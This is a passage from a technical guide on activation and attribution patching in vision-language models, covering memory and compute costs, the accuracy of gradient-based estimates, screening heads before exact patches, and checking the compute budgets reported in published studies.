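| Total with checkpointing | 17 GB | 28 GB |

The running example fits easily on an 80 GB GPU, but the largest image does not unless the program uses gradient checkpointing. With checkpointing, the program stores only the input to each layer and recomputes the layer's other activations when the backward pass reaches that layer. This adds about one forward pass, so the estimates for the running example take 0.18 seconds instead of 0.14.

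Two settings can cancel the savings from gradient estimates. If the weights aren't frozen, their gradients take about as much memory as the weights. Without checkpointing, eager attention stores at least 423 GB of attention maps for the backward pass on the largest image. Activation gradients don't need to stay in memory, because a hook can multiply each one by the recorded activation difference and save only the resulting score.

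### What the accuracy tests found

In an early test, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and typically overstated them by a factor of about two. Such estimates can evidently still be useful for ranking. Selecting connections by their estimates recovered circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand at least as well overall as a much slower search using exact patches.

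Kramár and colleagues tested the ranking on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They checked components in order of estimated effect and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried, including patching in blocks. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated texts.

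AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching, addresses two causes of missed components. One is the saturated softmax, which AtP* handles by recalculating the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less arithmetic than two forward passes, but it needs attention maps, which are a problem for large images.

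The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the answer and its opposite effect through later layers. When the two are nearly equal in size, a small error in estimating either can make the total look like zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass with one layer's contribution to the gradient removed each time, then averages the absolute estimates. For the 7B model, this adds 28 backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. Either way, that is far fewer passes than an exhaustive sweep needs.

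Kramár and colleagues did not test how close the estimates were to the exact values. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, did, using text-only models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The error depended heavily on what they patched:

| Patched component | Median error of the estimate | After second-order correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs (four models) | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
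| MLP neurons, after the activation function (two models) | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| MLP neurons, before the activation function (three models) | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Whole MLP output (one model) | 46% | 16% |
| Residual stream (two models) | 42–45% | 14% |

Head sweeps take the most compute, and gradient estimates for heads are among the most accurate. Estimates for the residual stream are poor, but an exact layer sweep of the running example takes only about 4 minutes with the shortcuts described earlier. A researcher with a moderate number of prompt pairs can therefore patch the residual stream exactly and use gradient estimates only for the heads.

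Median errors can be misleading, because most heads have little effect and the important ones may be harder to estimate. For the five heads with the largest effects, Zhang and Wang found average errors of 7 to 69% of the range of exact effects, depending on the model and task. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th of 144 by its exact effect but 27th by its estimated effect. A shortlist should therefore be several times longer than the number of sites the researcher expects to matter.

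Some of that error may have nothing to do with gradients. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations and should match the exact effect with enough points. But on one task with Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35, so something else in the comparison is probably contributing.

### Second-order corrections suit a shortlist

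Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the part of the network downstream of the patch. If δ is the difference between the two activations, the largest missing term is

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H contains the second derivatives of D, which describe how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. The term grows with the square of the difference. This may explain why whole residual-stream vectors are harder to estimate than single heads, which contribute only a small part of them.

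Earlier corrections accounted for the nonlinearity of the patched component itself, such as a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting neuron estimates for local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

The second-order correction adds the missing term to the estimate. A program can compute it without building H, by differentiating the gradient once more. The correction reduced the median error for heads by 72 to 90%, but it helped much less with some of the largest effects. For facts recalled by Llama-3.1-8B, the error on the top five heads fell only from 53.2 to 50.5%. On one task with Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps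 brought the error down to 18%. In the saturated softmax example, the correction would raise the estimate from 0.04 to 0.28 points, but the exact effect is 9.8 points.

The compute needed for the correction depends on how a program applies it. The paper's main comparison counts two backward passes for each head, while an appendix describes handling all components together in two backward passes per prompt. The combined version is much faster, but because it moves all the sites at once, it mixes each site's own curvature with its interactions with every other site. Neighbouring image tokens often carry the same information, so those interactions could be large. Correcting the estimate for a patch at a single site requires a separate computation for that site, which is practical for a shortlist but not for 802,816 heads.

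Even for a shortlist, exact patches are usually a better choice than second-order corrections. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both on MLP neurons in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Their figures work out to about 72 milliseconds per correction and 4 to 9 milliseconds per exact patch, and exact patches have no approximation error.

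The same objection applies more strongly to integrated gradients run separately for each head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 10 points per head take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang put this at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of around 8 billion parameters or more. Exact patching would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt and give the value that integrated gradients approximates.

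### Correcting estimates with exact patches

Zhang and colleagues' own method uses a few exact patches to correct the estimates for other sites. In each layer of Gemma 2, they measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons exactly. They chose 64 to cover the full range of estimates and the rest because they had the largest estimates. They then shifted the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the median error among those 64.

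This works because the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. The method reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same GPU time to exactly patch the sites with the largest estimates. The reductions were 11 to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% on Qwen3-32B. But the estimates were already accurate before correction. In one comparison on Gemma 2, their total error was 1.4 to 1.8% of the total effect, and both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a study that only needs to find the top sites would gain little from the method.

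The sample needs to be representative. When the researchers instead calculated the shift from the errors of the highest-ranked neurons, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Errors at sites with unusually large estimates are poor predictors of errors at ordinary sites.

They also tested using errors measured on some prompts to correct the estimated average effects of attention heads on other prompts. This reduced the error by 75 to 79% when the models recalled facts, but raised it by 52% when Qwen2.5-7B had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to. Where the method helped, it took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as the initial measurements had used. Most patching studies on images use fewer prompt pairs than that, so they would do better to use that compute for additional exact patches.

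### Image tokens are a harder case

All of those accuracy tests used text. The closest study on images is *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), which scored heads and neurons at every position in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. It used a form of integrated gradients that needs less compute. This method moves all the input embeddings together from one prompt to the other in five steps, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components.

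The scores were tested by keeping the highest-scoring components and replacing the activations of all the others with those from a different prompt. For tasks with images, keeping 3 to 20% of the components preserved more than 80% of the logit difference. This shows that the high-scoring set was largely sufficient, but not whether any single score was accurate, because an overrated component can stay in the set without reducing the logit difference.

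Bhutani and colleagues' results with gradient-ranked encoder tokens, described earlier, are also encouraging. But neither study compares estimated and exact effects one image token at a time, and the tests on text-only models don't either, so the 4 to 7% error for heads may not hold for images.

Gradient estimates may be less accurate for image swaps than for word swaps, because replacing a photograph can change every image token by a large amount, while replacing one word changes the input at only one position. The second-order term that the estimate leaves out quadruples when the difference between the two inputs doubles. Recolouring a mug should cause less error than substituting an unrelated photograph, since most of the scene stays the same, but the tokens over the mug matter most and may still differ a lot. Adding strong noise would probably cause more error than recolouring.

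Normalisation is another source of error. Before each attention and MLP block, the model rescales the residual stream according to its length. Kramár and colleagues cite a suggestion by their co-author Neel Nanda to treat the scaling factor as fixed when calculating gradients for large components. The patched and original vectors usually have similar lengths even when they point in different directions, so the factor should change little. They thought fixing the factor would probably help with the residual stream but did not test it there.

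Gradient estimates also can't replace group patching. The estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its tokens, so it can't show that two tokens are redundant or that the model's output depends on having both.

### One screen that worked and one that didn't

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) shows how much the quality of a screen can vary between models. It examines GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two robot-control models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Wulff and Cangelosi kept the images the same and changed the instruction, for example from "left" to "right". They calculated gradient estimates for every layer of the part that generates movements, using 10,000 samples, and then patched a subset of the layers exactly.

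The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The largest failures were changes of sign. At several layers of π0.5, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effects were strongly negative.

The gradient estimates produced plausible maps for both models, and only the exact patches showed that one map was unreliable. Because the images never changed, the result provides little evidence about how accurate the estimates are for image tokens. It does show that testing the estimates on one model can't establish their reliability on another, even with the same method and data.

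### Screening all the heads, then patching 400

For a head sweep of the running example, the program first estimates the effect at all 802,816 sites, preferably in both directions. It then runs exact patches on the 200 sites with the largest absolute estimates and on 200 others chosen at random. The 400 patched runs take 14 seconds per prompt pair. 100 pairs take 24 minutes, compared with about 790 hours for exhaustive sweeps.

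The top 200 sites need exact patches because some of their estimates will be too high. The results should report only the exact effects as measurements. If many of the last 50 sites on the list still have substantial effects, the program should continue down the ranking until such effects become rare.

The researcher uses the random sites to check for large effects that the screen missed. The researcher first decides how large an effect has to be to matter, say an R of at least 0.05 in either direction. If 3 of the 200 random sites reach that threshold, the screen has failed, because the result suggests that about 1.5% of the remaining sites, or 12,000, also reach it (95% confidence interval roughly 2,500 to 35,000).

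A small random sample can expose a bad screen, but finding no large effects in it doesn't establish that the screen is good. When a sample of n sites contains none, the 95% upper limit on the share of sites with large effects is about 3/n. For 200 sites that is 1.5%, so the screen could still have missed up to 12,000 heads.

Using more prompt pairs lowers the limit a lot if the program draws new random sites for each pair. With 100 pairs, it tests 20,000 random sites. If none has a large effect, the limit falls to 0.015%, or about 120 missed sites per pair on average. Lowering the limit to 100 sites for a single pair would take about 24,000 random patches, or 14 minutes, which is still only about 3% of the exhaustive sweep.

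The program can also use the runs more efficiently by taking half of the random sites from just below the shortlist, such as ranks 201 to 2,000. If 100 sites from that range show no large effects, the upper limit on missed sites there is 53. The other 100 should come from the rest of the ranking, because a saturated softmax can push an important site almost to the bottom.

Kramár and colleagues use another check, patching random subsets of the remaining sites together. They estimate each site's effect by comparing the runs that include it with those that don't, so every run provides some information about every site. From these estimates they calculate an upper limit on the largest effect the screen missed. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, which is doubtful for neighbouring image tokens.

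When estimated and exact effects disagree, the cause may be a programming error rather than nonlinearity. A quick test is to move a site 1% of the way from its green activation to its red one. If the code is correct, the change in D should be close to 1% of the estimated effect, because almost any smooth function is nearly linear over such a short distance. The test needs 32-bit precision because 16-bit rounding errors would hide a change that small.

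If the code is correct and the random sites still show large effects, a longer shortlist is unlikely to fix the problem. Kramár and colleagues were unsure about gradient estimates for coarse components, and they say other methods may be needed when long inputs are patched at every token and layer. They recommend patching blocks of sites for a single prompt pair, and random subsets of sites when there are many pairs.

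## Checking a reported budget

Papers often describe a patching sweep in a sentence or two, and the numbers don't always agree with each other. A reader can check them in a few minutes:

1. Multiply the stated factors (layers, token positions, heads, prompt pairs, directions) and compare the product with the stated total. Check the layers and heads against the model's configuration file.
2. Divide the number of runs by the time in seconds to get runs per second.
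3. Multiply by the FLOPs per run and compare the result with the GPU's peak.
4. List the sites that the sweep left out, and ask whether the conclusion depends on them.

The second and third steps amount to

implied rate = patched runs × FLOPs per run / (GPUs × seconds)

The dense 16-bit peak is 312 TFLOP per second for the A100 and A800, and 989 for the H100 and H200. If the implied rate is above the peak, the sweep can't have happened as described. A rate of a few per cent of the peak usually means that most of the time was spent on something other than the patched passes, such as generating text or loading images.

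One run can include several replacements, so the number of replacements can exceed the number of runs. For example, Salazar and colleagues repeated one experiment but patched the same tokens at three neighbouring layers at once, which triples the replacements but not the runs.

The check also works on proposals. Suppose a plan allows 100 H100-hours to patch every head at every image token of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 50 pairs of full HD screenshots. This requires 105 million runs, or 293 per second per GPU. At 37.3 TFLOP each, they need 10,900 TFLOP per second, 11 times the H100's peak. Restarting at the patched layer and token would cut the arithmetic to about a quarter, but would still require nearly three times the peak.

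The fourth step needs judgement, because the omitted sites may be the ones that matter. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. Each image had 144 tokens, and each square covered four. Patching only the tokens over two of the squares, to swap their positions, did not reliably change the answer, but it changed reliably when they also patched the strips of background above and below those squares. A sweep limited to the objects would have missed most of the position information.

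### 12,600 runs in five minutes

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied yes/no questions that vision-language models get wrong. Most come from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a photograph. In 91% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on POPE, the correct answer was the top prediction at some middle layer. Zhang patched individual heads to test whether this mid-layer answer affects the output, and reports that no answers changed in 12,600 patched runs.

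The paper gives the sweep as 21 layers × 3 positions × 32 heads × 50 pairs. The product is 100,800, eight times the stated total. The model also has 28 query heads per layer and 4 key-value heads, not 32. At least three other combinations do give 12,600:

- 21 layers × 3 positions × 4 key-value heads × 50 pairs
- 12 layers × 3 positions × 7 heads × 50 pairs
- 3 layers × 3 positions × 28 heads × 50 pairs

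The first keeps the printed number of layers. But Zhang describes patching individual attention heads, and analyses a head in another model through its output matrix, which applies to query heads. The second fits the 12 layers, 10 to 21, that the paper gives for Qwen. The range for InternVL3-8B, 6 to 26, contains 21 layers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads per layer, so the printed factors may come from these other two models in the study.

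The stated time is about five minutes on "a single A100/H100", which is 42 runs per second for 12,600 runs. The paper doesn't give the number of image tokens, but many POPE photographs are 640 by 480 pixels, which gives 391 image tokens and about 420 tokens in total. A full pass through the language model then takes 5.5 TFLOP. The table compares several interpretations of the sweep with the peak rates.

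| What ran in five minutes | TFLOP per second | Share of A100 peak | Share of H100 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,600 full language-model passes | 230 | 74% | 23% |
| The same, rerunning the vision encoder | 320 | 103% | 32% |
| 100,800 full language-model passes | 1,850 | 594% | 188% |
| 100,800 passes from the patched layer on | 930 | 297% | 94% |
| 100,800 passes from the patched layer and token on | 325 | 104% | 33% |

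The last two rows assume that a run recomputes half of the layers on average. The last row also accounts for the three patched positions. Patching the first token, the last image token or the last text token leaves about 420, 20 or 1 tokens to compute, respectively.

The smaller total therefore fits the stated time, comfortably on an H100 but only with an unusually efficient program on an A100. Five minutes is too short for 100,800 full passes on either GPU, but long enough for that many partial passes on an H100 if the program reuses results from both the earlier layers and the earlier tokens. According to the method section, the model was "re-run" from the patched layer onward, which suggests at least some reuse, but the section doesn't mention reusing results from earlier tokens.

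However, another figure in the paper suggests that the sweeps took longer. Zhang reports a total of about 2 A100-hours for all the per-head sweeps on three models, plus a small follow-up on one head. The longest time given for any experiment is five minutes, so three sweeps should take at most 15 minutes. A Qwen sweep of 100,800 runs at 42 per second would take 40 minutes, which fits the two-hour total better. Loading the models and repeating failed runs could also explain the extra time.

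The arithmetic shows that the printed factors don't produce the printed total and that the head count is wrong, but not which heads the program patched. If the second or third combination is right, the sweep covered 84 of the model's 784 query heads. The paper announces a code release, and the loop bounds in that code should identify the patched heads.

A check of the budget should also establish whether the program itself assumed 32 heads, because this mistake may not cause an error. The heads' combined output has 3,584 numbers, which divides evenly into 32 slices of 112. The real heads have 128 numbers each, so most of these slices would contain parts of two heads.

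### What the 12,600 runs could have found

A third of the 12,600 runs patch the first token of the prompt, which could not have had any effect. That token is the same fixed marker in every run and can attend only to itself, so its activations are identical in both runs of a pair. The other 8,400 runs are informative.

Half of those runs patch the last image token, in the bottom right corner of the photograph. None of the runs patch the other 390 or so image tokens or the words of the question. Patching all 784 heads at all 391 image tokens for 50 pairs would take 15.3 million runs, or about 100 hours at the reported speed.

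The choice of pairs is a more serious problem than the run count. When the correct answer was "yes" and the model wrongly said "no", Zhang took the replacement activations from a question the model had correctly answered "no", so both unpatched runs ended in "no". The study counted a patch as successful only if it changed the answer to "yes", but even replacing the last token's whole vector after the final layer would have produced "no". Zhang chose these pairs so that a patch could not succeed just by copying the second run's answer, but they also make zero successes likely whether or not a head matters.

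The study found one head in InternVL3-8B where patching changed 13 of 50 answers. In a follow-up on 50 other pairs, patching that head changed 16 answers, while replacing the patch with a random vector of the same size changed 7 and replacing it with zeros changed 5. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the model rather than from the information in the patch.

### Seconds per sample that don't add up to the hours

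In their study of redundant components in five models, Liu and colleagues report two timings for the same sweep on H200 GPUs. Patching 1,000 samples took about 2 to 18 hours per model, and the time per sample ranged from 1.8 seconds for Llama-3.2-Vision to 18 seconds for InternVL3-14B. But at those speeds, 1,000 samples would take only 0.5 to 5 hours, about a quarter of the reported total at each end of the range.

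The sweep patches the whole attention output and the whole MLP output at each layer, without splitting them by token or head. InternVL3-14B has 48 layers, so each sample needs 96 patched runs, plus 2 ordinary ones. The reported 18 seconds per sample works out to 5.4 runs per second, but the reported 18 hours for the whole set works out to 1.5 runs per second.

Peak compute rates can't be used to choose between 5.4 and 1.5 runs per second, because the implementation details omit the number of image tokens. Depending on how many tiles InternVL3 used per image, 5.4 runs per second needs roughly 40 to 470 TFLOP per second, and 1.5 needs roughly 12 to 130. An H200 could reach any of these rates.

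The paper's other timings are more consistent with the reported hours. A later experiment patched the selected components separately and then together on 400 samples, and took 2 to 3 hours per model. InternVL3-14B has 45 such components, so with the joint and ordinary runs there are about 49 runs per sample. That is 1.8 to 2.7 runs per second, which is closer to the 1.5 implied by the reported hours than to 5.4. The paper also says that all the experiments on one model fit within 24 hours, which would be a strangely loose limit if the main sweep took at most 5 hours. The reported hours are therefore the better basis for budgeting a similar study.

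### 200 GPU hours over ten models

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten models which quadrant of a photograph an object was in. They added a multiple of the difference between the average activations for two quadrants, rather than copying an activation from another run. They did this one layer at a time, at either the object's name in the question or the last token, and tried seven wordings of the instruction. They report about 200 A800 GPU-hours in total, and 20 to 40 minutes for each combination of layer, wording and position on one model.

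Ten models, seven wordings and two positions make 140 combinations. Testing eight layers for each makes 1,120 cells, which would take 370 to 750 hours at the stated speed. In 200 hours, only 300 to 600 cells could be run if each uses one GPU, and fewer if some need two. The paper's tables mark some conditions as not run, so its "full experimental grid" evidently leaves out some combinations.

The reported time per cell is also surprisingly long. For the 7B and 8B models, a cell consists of 600 passes that push each of 200 photographs towards three wrong quadrants, and 600 control passes that use a random direction. These 1,200 passes should take about a minute on an A800 at 40% utilisation.

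The stated 20 to 40 minutes may instead cover the experiments that generated answers of up to 128 tokens. Those experiments used 120 photographs and produced 360 patched answers, 360 controls and 120 ordinary answers, for a total of 840. If all 840 ran to the full 128 tokens, the stated time works out to 11 to 22 milliseconds per token. That speed is plausible, because an A800 needs at least 7 milliseconds per token to read a 7B model's weights.

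The head count needs checking in this study too. Wang and Xu describe switching off each of 32 heads in four layers of InternVL3-8B, but its language model has the same dimensions as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with 28 heads per layer. They single out head 21 of one layer as a possible cause of an effect. If their program cut the output into 32 slices, "head 21" would combine parts of two real heads.

### The budgets side by side

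"Not given" in the table means that the study's description of its set-up and compute leaves the number out.

| Study | Models | Image tokens | Sites per pair or sample | Pairs or samples | Hardware | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Not given | 252 (2,016 from the printed factors) | 50 | A100 or H100 | 5 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | Five, 7B to 14B | Not given | 56 to 96 | 1,000 | H200 | 2 to 18 hours per model |
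| Wang and Xu | Ten, 4B to 32B | Not given | 1 per cell | 120 to 200, with 3 targets each | A800 | 20 to 40 minutes per cell, 200 hours in total |
| Bhutani and colleagues | Seven, 7B to 24B | 70 to 576 | 16 token groups | 128 to 167 per model | A100 | Not given |

The row for Bhutani and colleagues covers their main layer sweep on one benchmark. There were more runs than pairs because they asked each question with the options in several orders and counted the majority result as one outcome. The benchmark has 591 questions for 149 images, or about four versions per image.

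None of the four studies patched individual heads at every image token. Two arXiv searches found no other study that did, but two searches are too few to conclude that none exists.

In the closest match, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested heads and image tokens in separate analyses. They first blocked attention from one head at a time to the image. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. They then switched off different combinations of many heads and used linear regression to estimate each head's contribution. They did the same for image tokens in a second regression.

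Testing every pair of head and image token in LLaVA-1.5-7B would take 1,024 × 576 = 589,824 runs per image. For the 200 images in that study, full runs would take about 670 H100-hours at 400 TFLOP per second.

### What a paper should report

*Mind the Spike* (2026), a study of unusually large activations in vision-language models, includes a short but useful compute statement. It lists the GPU, software versions and number format, and reports about 0.1 seconds per forward pass on an 8B model. One experiment runs 200 questions under seven conditions and reportedly takes under three minutes. That is 1,400 passes, or about 140 seconds at that speed, so the figures agree. The reported total is about 53 GPU-hours, excluding exploratory runs.

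For a patching sweep, a reader needs the following to reproduce the cost:

- The exact model version, with its number of layers, query heads and key-value heads. Gandikota and colleagues give all of these.
- The image size, the number of image tokens after processing and the number of text tokens. If the images vary, the paper should give the range and the total. Cui and colleagues list the token grid for each model, along with the number of tokens each object covers.
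- The patched components, layers and token positions, and whether "head" means a query head or a key-value head.
- The number of prompt pairs left after exclusions, the directions of patching and the number of noise seeds.
- The number of patched runs that the program counted, next to the product of the factors.
- The part of the model that each run recomputed, and whether that included the vision encoder.
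- The metric, and the number of generated tokens if it needs a written answer.
- The GPU model and number of GPUs, the number format, the attention implementation and the batch size.
- The time for the patched runs alone, and separately the time for loading, recording activations, failed runs and exploratory work.

For a layer sweep of the running example, the central part could read: "28 layers × 1,024 image tokens × 100 pairs × 2 directions = 5,734,400 patched runs. Each was a full language-model pass over 1,074 tokens with the encoder output cached, and together they took 57 hours on one H100." A reader can calculate that the program averaged 28 runs and about 400 TFLOP per second.
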